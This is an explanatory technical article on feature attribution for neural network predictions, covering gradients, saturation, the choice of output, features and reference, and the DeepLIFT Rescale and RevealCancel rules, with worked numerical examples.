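# Feature attribution for neural network predictions and its effect on user trust

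## What a feature attribution says about a prediction

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single prediction of a machine learning model. An attribution method gives each feature of the input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. A feature is one element of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word piece in a sentence, a letter in a strand of DNA, or a laboratory value in a patient's record. The list of numbers is the attribution. A heat map shows the attribution over an image, with stronger colour for larger contributions.

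*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates feature attribution with a model that predicts flu. The attribution for one patient lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge about flu to decide whether to accept the prediction. The doctor wouldn't need an attribution method for a small decision tree, because the path through the tree gives the reasons for the prediction, but a neural network has no such path.

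### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a nonlinear function to the result, because without one the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. A simple, common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

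Attribution is easy when the score is a weighted sum. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with this case, in which the score of an image is w·I + b and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Here I is the list of pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. Multiplying a pixel's weight by its value gives its contribution to the score, so a weight of 3 on a value of 2 adds 6.

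When a network has ReLUs between its input and output, no single list of weights describes it. The closest substitute is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Used as weights, these rates give the weighted sum that best matches the network very close to the input. The gradient takes little computation because one backward pass through the layers produces all the rates.

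This kind of attribution explains a prediction the network has already made, and it changes neither the network nor the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes the result as a much simpler model that approximates the network around one input. This explanation model is φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is that feature's contribution.

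### What the numbers mean

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines the attribution of a network F's prediction at an input x with n features, relative to a reference input x′. It is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction F(x). The reference, which many authors call the baseline, is a neutral input, such as a black image. It is needed because people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause, and the reference represents the case without it.

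Many methods are also designed for completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). The contributions then have the same units as the output. For example, if a model sets insurance premiums and a customer's missed payment has a contribution of $40, that $40 is part of the difference between the customer's premium and the reference premium.

An attribution applies to one prediction, and the reasons for another can be quite different. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) show this with a classifier that separates the iris species versicolor from two others, setosa and virginica. It puts setosa in the non-versicolor class because its petals are smaller than versicolor's, and virginica in the same class because its petals are larger. A summary over all the flowers could show that petal size matters without showing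 that it works in both directions, or the two effects could cancel out.

An attribution is also not a causal claim about the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), explains that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. For example, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* predicts live births after fertility treatment. Embryo quality may receive a large contribution, but this is not evidence that improving it would raise the chance of a birth, because the data are observational and several of the predictors are correlated.

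Even the sign of a contribution can mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a small diabetes example in which high values of one variable receive negative contributions, as if the variable protected against the disease. A model can produce this pattern when it uses a variable only to correct what it infers from another one. The pattern can also appear when the variable does lower the risk, and the attribution alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

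### A network that defeats gradients and deletions

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents the DeepLIFT method, illustrates the difficulty that motivated much of the later work. Its example is a network with two inputs, i₁ and i₂, and two neurons. The hidden neuron computes h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), and the output neuron computes y = 1 − h. Both inputs are 0 in the reference.

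| i₁ | i₂ | 1 − i₁ − i₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

On these four inputs, the network computes a logical "or", like an alarm that goes off when at least one of two laboratory values is abnormal.

Suppose both values are abnormal, so that i₁ = i₂ = 1 and y = 1. The output on the reference is 0, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the inputs. The sum inside the ReLU is −1, and it stays below zero after a tiny change to either input. So h stays at 0, y stays at 1, and the gradient is zero for both inputs. Multiplying the gradient by the input values, a common refinement, still gives zero.

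Deletion, which sets one input to its reference value and measures how far the output falls, also gives each input a contribution of zero. Setting i₁ to 0 gives the third row of the table and setting i₂ to 0 gives the second, and y is still 1 in both rows. Setting both inputs to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, so together they account for the whole output, even though both methods assign zero to each.

This condition is called saturation, meaning that further evidence no longer changes the output. If both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of that range and stays at 1 over the second. Taking the gradient at the reference would not help much, because it is 1 for each input there, which gives a total of 2 when the correct total is 1.

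Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), and compare x = 2 with a reference of 0. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit. Deleting the input returns the output to 0, which correctly credits the input with the whole change. Deletion fails when a second input can produce the same output on its own, because deleting either one then changes nothing and neither gets credit. It can also give too much credit. In a network that computes max(0, i₁ + i₂ − 1), the output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and deleting either input reduces it to 0. Each input therefore gets a credit of 1, for a total of 2, although the output changed by only 1.

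The gradient accurately measures how the score responds to a very small change in the input. Simonyan and colleagues read its size as an indication of which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most. But someone who asks why an alarm is on rather than off is asking about a large change, and in a saturated network small and large changes can have very different effects.

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for saturation beyond toy examples, in a 22-layer image classifier called GoogleNet. They took thirty random photographs, scaled the brightness of each from black up to its actual level, and recorded the score of the winning class. The score flattened for every image, and for most of them it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. Logits and intermediate layers flattened too, so the softmax was not the cause. In a photograph of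 a reflex camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blackened those regions, the probability of "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. The test covered one architecture and a small sample, but it shows that saturation occurs in a network that classifies well. The researchers guess that training causes it, because gradients flatten once the network has learned a feature and the input lies far from the decision boundary.

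### Where the methods came from

In 2009 Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient as an explanation of single decisions, and noted that it vanishes where the predicted probability is flat. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to deep image networks in 2013 and called the result a saliency map. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a form of deletion, in which the experimenter covers parts of an image and watches the classifier's output. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The method starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their weighted values, so that the total stays constant. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off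 random parts of the input and fits a small weighted sum to the model's responses. The first DeepLIFT paper, *Not Just a Black Box* by Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), pointed out that a ReLU which does not fire "can still carry information", and that the original rules of layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear units. DeepLIFT therefore compares every neuron with its value on the reference instead of taking a slope. Integrated gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues, keeps the slopes but accumulates them along the path from reference to input. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee placed six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, in one class, and proved that only one member of the class has three properties they considered desirable. That member uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory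 for sharing a joint gain among players, and they named the resulting framework SHAP. Dozens of methods now exist, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that none is free of assumptions.

### Who asks for attributions

Developers use feature attributions to find faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. The attributions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test messages had the same pattern, so the high accuracy didn't guarantee that the classifier would perform well on other data.

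*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider audience for explanations, including expert users such as clinicians, who want to know whether to act on a prediction. They usually see the prediction in a decision support system, which is software that offers a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to a person. They need the explanation at the same time as the prediction.

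Regulators have a different interest, since they must judge a model before anyone uses it. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracies were 86.5% and 87.1%, so accuracy gave little reason to choose between them. DeepLIFT showed that age, gender and ethnicity had almost no importance in the first network, while age and gender mattered more in the second. The first also put more weight on features a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. A regulator can ask about these specific differences, but they don't prove that the first network is fairer, because other features can carry the same information as a protected one.

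Predictions also affect people who never use the system, such as mortgage applicants, patients and offenders in custody. They may want grounds to contest the outcome. An attribution can help them show that a particular feature counted against them, but it cannot show that using the feature was justified. McDermid and colleagues argue that the people who chose the data and built the model must provide that justification. Service providers, accident investigators, courts and insurers also have reasons to ask for explanations.

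All of them need to know whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model computes, or merely plausible, meaning it matches what a person would expect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, because the judge will mistake it for the model's real reasoning.

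Trust, a user's attitude that the system will help under uncertainty, similarly differs from reliance, the degree to which the system's output changes what the user does. A person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

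## Choosing the output, the features and the reference

Computing an attribution requires choosing an output to explain, a set of features to divide it among, and a reference to compare the input with. Software often sets all three by default, and changing any of them can change the attribution even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey put these choices at the top of a ten-item checklist of what a study should report.

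### The output

Users of a classifier normally see a probability, but feature attribution is usually applied to the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues show why with a two-input model. Its logit is y = x₁ + x₂, and its probability is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), the two-class equivalent of softmax. In the reference, both inputs are 0 and the probability is 0.5.

When x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is almost exactly 1. The contributions must add up to the difference from the reference probability, which is 0.5, and x₁ gets all of it. When both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each input gets 0.25. The contribution of x₁ has halved even though x₁ has doubled. Its contributions to the logit are 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, which makes the two cases comparable.

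Logit contributions also have a drawback when a display shows a probability, because they don't add up to the number on the screen. Adding 1 to the logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

With more than two classes, explaining a single logit can also mislead, because softmax computes each class's probability from all the logits. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows a photograph containing a passenger car and a locomotive. Both objects contribute positively to the logit for "passenger car", but the locomotive also raises the logit for "locomotive". When the explanation covers the ratio of class probabilities instead, the locomotive counts against "passenger car".

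Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a feature's average contribution over all n classes from its contribution to class c:

C′(c) = C(c) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(j)

If a feature adds 3, 2 and 1 to the logits of three classes, its normalised contributions are 1, 0 and −1. A feature that adds 2 to every logit correctly gets 0, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that without such a correction, two networks can have very different logit gradients even if they give identical probabilities for every input near the one in question. This happens when one network adds an amount to every logit that varies with the input.

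The average gives every class the same weight, however implausible, so in a model with 200 classes a close rival gets only 1/200 of the weight. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found that subtracting the average barely changed the heat maps. The method they were replicating weights each rival class by its probability among the rivals, so the strongest competitor counts most. For gradients, the result has the same pattern as an explanation of the probability p itself, because the gradient of p equals the weighted contrast multiplied by p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

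They tested the weighting on photographs of birds, using images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They produced the explanations with Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from a late layer of an image network, and blurred everything except the areas marked as evidence for the second species. Before the blurring, that species had 28.8% of the combined probability of the top two. Its share rose to 46.1% with explanations of the logit and to 75.9% with the weighted version. So the logit explanations found evidence for the second species, but much of that evidence also supported the most likely one.

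Researchers have not agreed on which output suits which method. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, including for integrated gradients, but prefer logits for Grad-CAM because its gradients vanish when the probability is close to 1. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) settles on almost the reverse, with probabilities for the Grad-CAM family and logits for gradient and integration methods. It also found that the difference between the two outputs shrinks as the number of classes grows. Lerma and Lucas argue mainly from the mathematics, while the benchmark relies on tests with planted triggers, and neither seems enough to establish which output to use.

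When the user has a specific alternative in mind, explaining the difference between two logits avoids much of the trouble. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this for concepts that it extracts from a network's hidden layers, using z(a) − z(b) as the target for classes a and b. This difference is the log of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, and the difference does not saturate as softmax probabilities do.

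Models that predict a quantity have no softmax, but they may have many outputs. A weather model can forecast a whole map, and the analyst must reduce it to one number, such as the average over a region. Higgs, Jones and colleagues warn in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) that explaining this combined number can miss structure that explaining each output separately would reveal.

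### The features

An attribution for a photograph can score pixels or regions, and one for a text can score word pieces or whole words. In a patient's record, the features can be single measurements or groups, such as all the tests of kidney function. Small units often give noisy results that people find hard to read. XRAI, a method for images that Sarpong and Commey describe, therefore splits the picture into regions, adds up the integrated gradients in each one and divides the total by the region's area. Dividing by area stops a region from ranking high merely because it is large, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

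Adding the attributions of a word's pieces preserves the total but hides cancellation. If two pieces contribute 0.5 and −0.4, the word gets 0.1 and appears to have hardly mattered. Grouping features before computing attributions can also give a different result from grouping them afterwards. In the alarm network of the previous section, deleting the two abnormal values one at a time gives each an attribution of 0, but deleting them together gives the group an attribution of 1.

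Image displays usually group features in a way the viewer doesn't see. A colour pixel has three values, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) follows the common practice of adding up their contributions, taking the absolute value and capping the largest one per cent. In the resulting heat map, evidence for the class looks the same as evidence against it.

Categories also need grouping because many models represent a category as several columns of zeros and ones, so that smoking status becomes "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation can then count the fact that a patient doesn't smoke twice, once for each column, or split its effect arbitrarily between the two. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) add up the columns' attributions to get the total effect of a category in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*.

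They also show how much grouping values can hide a feature's importance. They used SHAP to explain their model's predictions of whether a person in Virginia earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. They then divided age into 12 equal ranges and replaced each exact age with the median of its range. The model stayed the same, and both explanations agreed with its prediction, but the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. In some cases the rank of age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly 0.

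In their example, a loan applicant is 30. If few applicants are that young, an age of 30 stands out. If the age is instead given as "under 50", which describes most applicants, the same person looks typical, and a typical value receives little attribution. A lender could use this to hide age discrimination from an auditor without changing the model. An auditor should therefore ask for the explanation in terms of the original measurements.

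### The reference

Even for a weighted sum, the attribution depends on the choice of reference. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, note that feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is its reference value. This reduces to the familiar weight times value when every reference value is zero.

Suppose a hospital computes a risk score as 0.02 × heart rate + 0.3 × lactate. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate of 4 has a score of 3.4.

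| Reference | Heart rate | Lactate | Reference score | Contribution of heart rate | Contribution of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ward average | 80 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Healthy person | 60 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Same patient yesterday | 108 | 1.5 | 2.61 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

All four rows are arithmetically correct. With the ward average as the reference, heart rate and lactate contribute equally. With yesterday's values as the reference, almost the whole rise comes from lactate, and a doctor needs this comparison to decide what has changed overnight. If yesterday's heart rate had been 115, its contribution would be −0.1, so even the sign depends on the reference. Zeros are the least useful reference, because more than half of the 2.2 attributed to heart rate would also be attributed to a healthy person's heart rate of 60.

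Neural networks behave in the same way. Mamalakis and colleagues trained one to estimate the average temperature of the globe from a map of one year's temperatures in a climate simulation. For the year 2022 it gave 15.4°C. They explained this single prediction against four references:

- an all-zero map, for which the network gave about 0°C
- the average for 1850–1880, at 14.1°C
- the year 2025, at 15.7°C
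- the average for 2070–2100, at 18°C

The contributions therefore had to add up to 15.4, 1.3, −0.3 and −2.6 degrees. The choice of reference also changed which regions got the credit. With a reference of zero, most of it went to the tropics and subtropics, which shows little more than that the Earth is not frozen. The Himalayas mattered little in that case but stood out when the reference was 1850–1880. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, gave nearly identical maps whenever they shared a reference. The reference therefore mattered far more than the method here, although the methods might differ more on other networks, since this one was small and nearly linear.

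To choose a reference, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that analysts ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use all zeros, which is the background of the images. Zeros make less sense for DNA. The network receives four numbers for each position, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter that is present, so four zeros mean no letter at all. For DNA they use the background frequencies of the letters, which were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T in their simulated data, or they shuffle the sequence several times and average the results. The background frequencies don't match any real sequence, because no position can hold 0.3 of an A. A shuffled sequence has real letters, but in the same numbers as the original, so the comparison cannot show that the network responds to the overall mix of letters.

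Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's difference from the reference, so with a black reference, black pixels get no attribution, even though they are often part of the object in a photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a killer whale whose black parts stay unlit in the heat map. A reference of any other single colour hides pixels of that colour instead. The article also gives a medical example, in which a reference of zero means that a patient's blood sugar of 0 gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

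The article compares several alternatives for images and finds no clear winner:

- An image as different as possible from the original hides no colour, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so doesn't represent missing information.
- A blurred copy removes detail in a way that looks natural to people. It favours edges and fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring.
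- Random noise avoids a fixed colour, but some of its pixels match the image by chance and leave specks in the heat map.
- Averaging over many references, such as other images from the training data, reduces these accidents but takes more computation to settle on stable values.

Averaging over many references can also hide differences in a feature's contribution. If half the ward has a heart rate of 90 and the other half 130, the patient's heart rate of 110 contributes 0.4 against one half and −0.4 against the other, which averages to 0.

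For tables of measurements, a population average may not match any real case. Many analysts rescale their inputs so that zero stands for the average, and a zero reference then means an average case. Higgs and colleagues point out that such a state may never occur. Without the rescaling, zero can be a worse reference. The chaotic system they studied, a three-variable model from weather research, never visits the all-zero state. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, note that some methods, such as gradient times input, compare with zero whether or not it is neutral for the prediction or resembles the data.

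For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from slides without tumours as the reference for a tumour slide. It rejects an all-zero reference because zeros may have an unintended meaning for the network, and the dataset average because it leans towards the more common class. Random samples can come from the same class as the slide being explained, which leaves little to contrast. Comparing tumour slides with tumour-free ones fits the pathologist's question well, but if the two sets also differ in staining, the method can attribute the prediction partly to staining.

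### How much the reference matters in tests

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the reference on 500 photographs, using a score that is higher when an attribution ranks the pixels that most affect the prediction first. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which follows a different path from the reference to the image, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345 and did best with black, so a reference that suits one method may not suit another.

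How well a reference works also depends on the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried many references on two image networks, EVA-02 and ResNet101. On both networks, references of one fixed colour had average scores similar to one another, though the choice of colour can still matter for individual images, since a black reference hides the black parts of a whale. Uniform random noise reduced the overlap between the highlighted area and the object by 31% on EVA-02, but gave the best overlap of any reference on ResNet101. References that destroy the structure of the image cut the overlap by 56 to 80% on EVA-02 and by at most 15% on ResNet101.

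These scores also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement can change which attribution method ranks first, so an analyst can't choose a reference by its score alone.

Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the reference as a fault only when researchers fail to state which one they used, or present the result as the only correct attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues say that methods being compared should all use the same reference. Changing the reference changes the question, so a difference in results can otherwise be mistaken for a disagreement between the methods.

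## Computing contributions with DeepLIFT

After an analyst chooses an output, a set of features and a reference, DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) computes the contributions by comparing each neuron's value on the input with its value on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues designed the method to avoid rerunning the network for every feature.

### The algorithm step by step

The computation has five steps:

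1. Run the network on the reference and record the value of every neuron.
2. Run the network on the actual input and record the same values.
3. Subtract the first set of values from the second. The result for each neuron x is its difference-from-reference, Δx = x − x⁰.
4. Compute a multiplier for each connection between a neuron and the next one.
5. Work backwards from the output, combining the multipliers until every feature has one, and multiply it by the feature's difference-from-reference to get the contribution.

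A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it. If C(x→t) is the contribution of neuron x to a later neuron t, then

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

It resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole distance from the reference to the input.

A feature usually affects the output by several routes. The chain rule for multipliers multiplies along each route and adds up the results:

m(x→t) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t)

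Here the yⱼ are the neurons in the layer between x and t. Ordinary gradients combine in the same way, so DeepLIFT also needs only one backward pass.

The chain rule also preserves completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. Suppose the contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, and the contributions of the yⱼ to t add up to Δt. The features' contributions to t then add up to Σᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) m(yⱼ→t) Δxᵢ. Summing over the features first gives Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) Δyⱼ, which equals Δt. If completeness holds at every layer, it therefore holds for the whole network.

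A network alternates between weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and DeepLIFT has rules for both. The Linear rule covers the weighted sums. For the nonlinear functions, the analyst can choose between the Rescale and RevealCancel rules.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

For a weighted sum y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the bias b is the same on the reference and on the input, so it cancels in the difference Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ and receives no contribution. The Linear rule uses the weight wᵢ as the multiplier, so each input contributes wᵢΔxᵢ.

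The Rescale rule applies to a function with a single input, y = f(x), such as a ReLU. Since x is the only possible source of the change in y, it gets all of it:

m(x→y) = Δy / Δx

When Δx is close to zero this ratio becomes numerically unstable, and the gradient can take its place.

These two rules are enough to compute contributions in the alarm network from the first section, where gradients and deletions both failed. When both inputs are 1, the network has the following values, where z is the sum inside the ReLU.

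| Quantity | Reference | Input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = max(0, z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from i₁ to z is its weight, −1. The multiplier from z to h is −1 / −2 = 0.5, and the one from h to y is −1. The product of the three multipliers is 0.5, and multiplying by Δi₁ = 1 gives a contribution of 0.5. The calculation for i₂ is identical, and the two contributions add up to the whole change in the output. The multiplier from z to h accounts for the part of the range where the ReLU was active, which the gradient misses.

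If the inputs were 3 and 1, Δz would be −4, the multiplier from z to h would be 0.25, and the contributions would be 0.75 and 0.25. The larger input gets the larger contribution, although either input alone would have set off the alarm.

Rescale also avoids jumps in contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the ReLU y = max(0, x − 10), which has a bias of −10, and a reference of 0. Gradient times input divides the output between x and the bias.

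| x | Output | Gradient × input, for x | Gradient × input, for the bias | DeepLIFT, for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | −10 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | −10 | 2 |

At x = 10.1, DeepLIFT's multiplier is 0.1 / 10.1, or about 0.0099, and multiplying it by 10.1 gives a contribution of 0.1. Between the first row and the second, the output rises by 0.1, but the contribution from gradient times input rises by 10.1. If x were a laboratory value, ordinary measurement error could make it look irrelevant one day and decisive the next under gradient times input.

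### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale can hide an input whose effect another input cancels. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂)

When i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, with a reference of 0 for both, the ReLU's input and output are both 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, i₁ contributes 3 and i₂ contributes −1. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, which leaves i₁ with a contribution of 3 − 3 = 0 and i₂ with 0 − (−1) = 1. Rescale therefore gives all the credit to i₂, even though i₁ also affects the output, which would have been 0 if i₁ had stayed at 0.

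RevealCancel treats increases and decreases separately. It splits the difference at each neuron into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻. In a weighted sum, each product wᵢΔxᵢ goes to the positive or the negative part according to its sign. An input with Δxᵢ = 0 can still have positive and negative parts that cancel, so the Linear rule passes half of its weight to each side to keep them from dropping out. For a nonlinear function f, RevealCancel then computes

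Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part. Each numerator is the average of two effects: adding that part alone and adding it after the other part. This average is the part's Shapley value in a game whose two players are the positive and negative parts. The inputs within each part share its effect in proportion to their size.

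For the same example, x⁰ = 0, Δx⁺ = 3 and Δx⁻ = −1, which gives

Δy⁺ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.5

Δy⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 3) = −0.5

Through the ReLU, i₁ now contributes 2.5 and i₂ contributes −0.5. After the subtraction, i₁ contributes 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i₂ contributes 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

Both answers add up to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call the choice "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients gives the same scores as Rescale here. The scores of 0 and 1 identify the input that currently limits the output, which a user needs to know to raise the output. The scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are more useful to someone who wants to know which inputs were needed to raise it from zero.

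RevealCancel can also produce noise. Suppose a ReLU receives −4 on the reference input, and the actual input adds 5 and subtracts 3, for a total of −2. The ReLU outputs 0 in both cases, so Rescale assigns the inputs no contribution. RevealCancel assigns +0.5 to the positive inputs and −0.5 to the negative ones, because the positive part alone would have raised the sum to 1. These contributions cancel in the total but still appear in a heat map. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale when sums below the threshold are only noise.

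### The original experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules in 2017 on two small networks. The first classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its contribution to the target digit from its contribution to the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. If the attribution is good, erasing these pixels should remove the strokes that distinguish the two digits. The researchers measured how far the log-odds moved from the original digit towards the target in 1,000 test images.

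DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds the most among the backpropagation methods in the digit test, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so the researchers infer that saturation is uncommon in this network. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well DeepLIFT handles saturation, the problem that motivated it. It mainly supports separating positive from negative contributions.

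The second test used simulated DNA. Regulatory proteins control genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. The researchers generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. The network had one output for GATA1, one for TAL1 and one for both together. For each motif, the researchers took the five best matches in every test sequence and compared the strength of each match with its total contribution.

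A TAL1 match should contribute to the "TAL1" and "both" outputs and not to "GATA1", and stronger matches should contribute more. The methods failed in different ways:

- Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, gave TAL1 matches credit for the "GATA1" output.
- Gradient times input jumped at a certain match strength and hardly distinguished between matches above it, so weak chance matches could get high scores. This is the threshold problem from the ReLU with a bias of −10.
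- Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale throughout sometimes gave TAL1 no credit for the "both" output in sequences that contained both motifs.

Using RevealCancel in the last, fully connected layer corrected the third failure. That layer has to detect when two things are present together, which is similar to taking the minimum of two numbers. Rescale worked better in the two convolutional layers, where RevealCancel added noise. The researchers think that these layers act as motif detectors, so a neuron that doesn't fire has probably received only noise. Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the software that accompanies the method, uses this mixture of rules by default for genomics.

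The researchers chose this mixture after seeing how the rules performed on their own simulation, so an independent test provides stronger evidence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) repeated the DNA task and compared several methods with Shapley values estimated from about 800,000 sampling steps for each of 50 sequences. The mixture came closest among the backpropagation methods, and only direct sampling and the paper's own approximation did better. This supports the mixture as an approximation of Shapley values, which are only one way to divide the credit.

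### Rescale as a modified gradient

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that DeepLIFT with Rescale is an ordinary gradient computation with one substitution. At each nonlinear function f, the backward pass uses

g = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

in place of the slope f′(z). Everything else stays the same, because the multiplier of a weighted sum is its weight, which is also its gradient. At the end, the software multiplies the result for each feature by its difference-from-reference. A programmer can therefore implement Rescale in a few lines by overriding the gradients in a standard library, without rebuilding the network.

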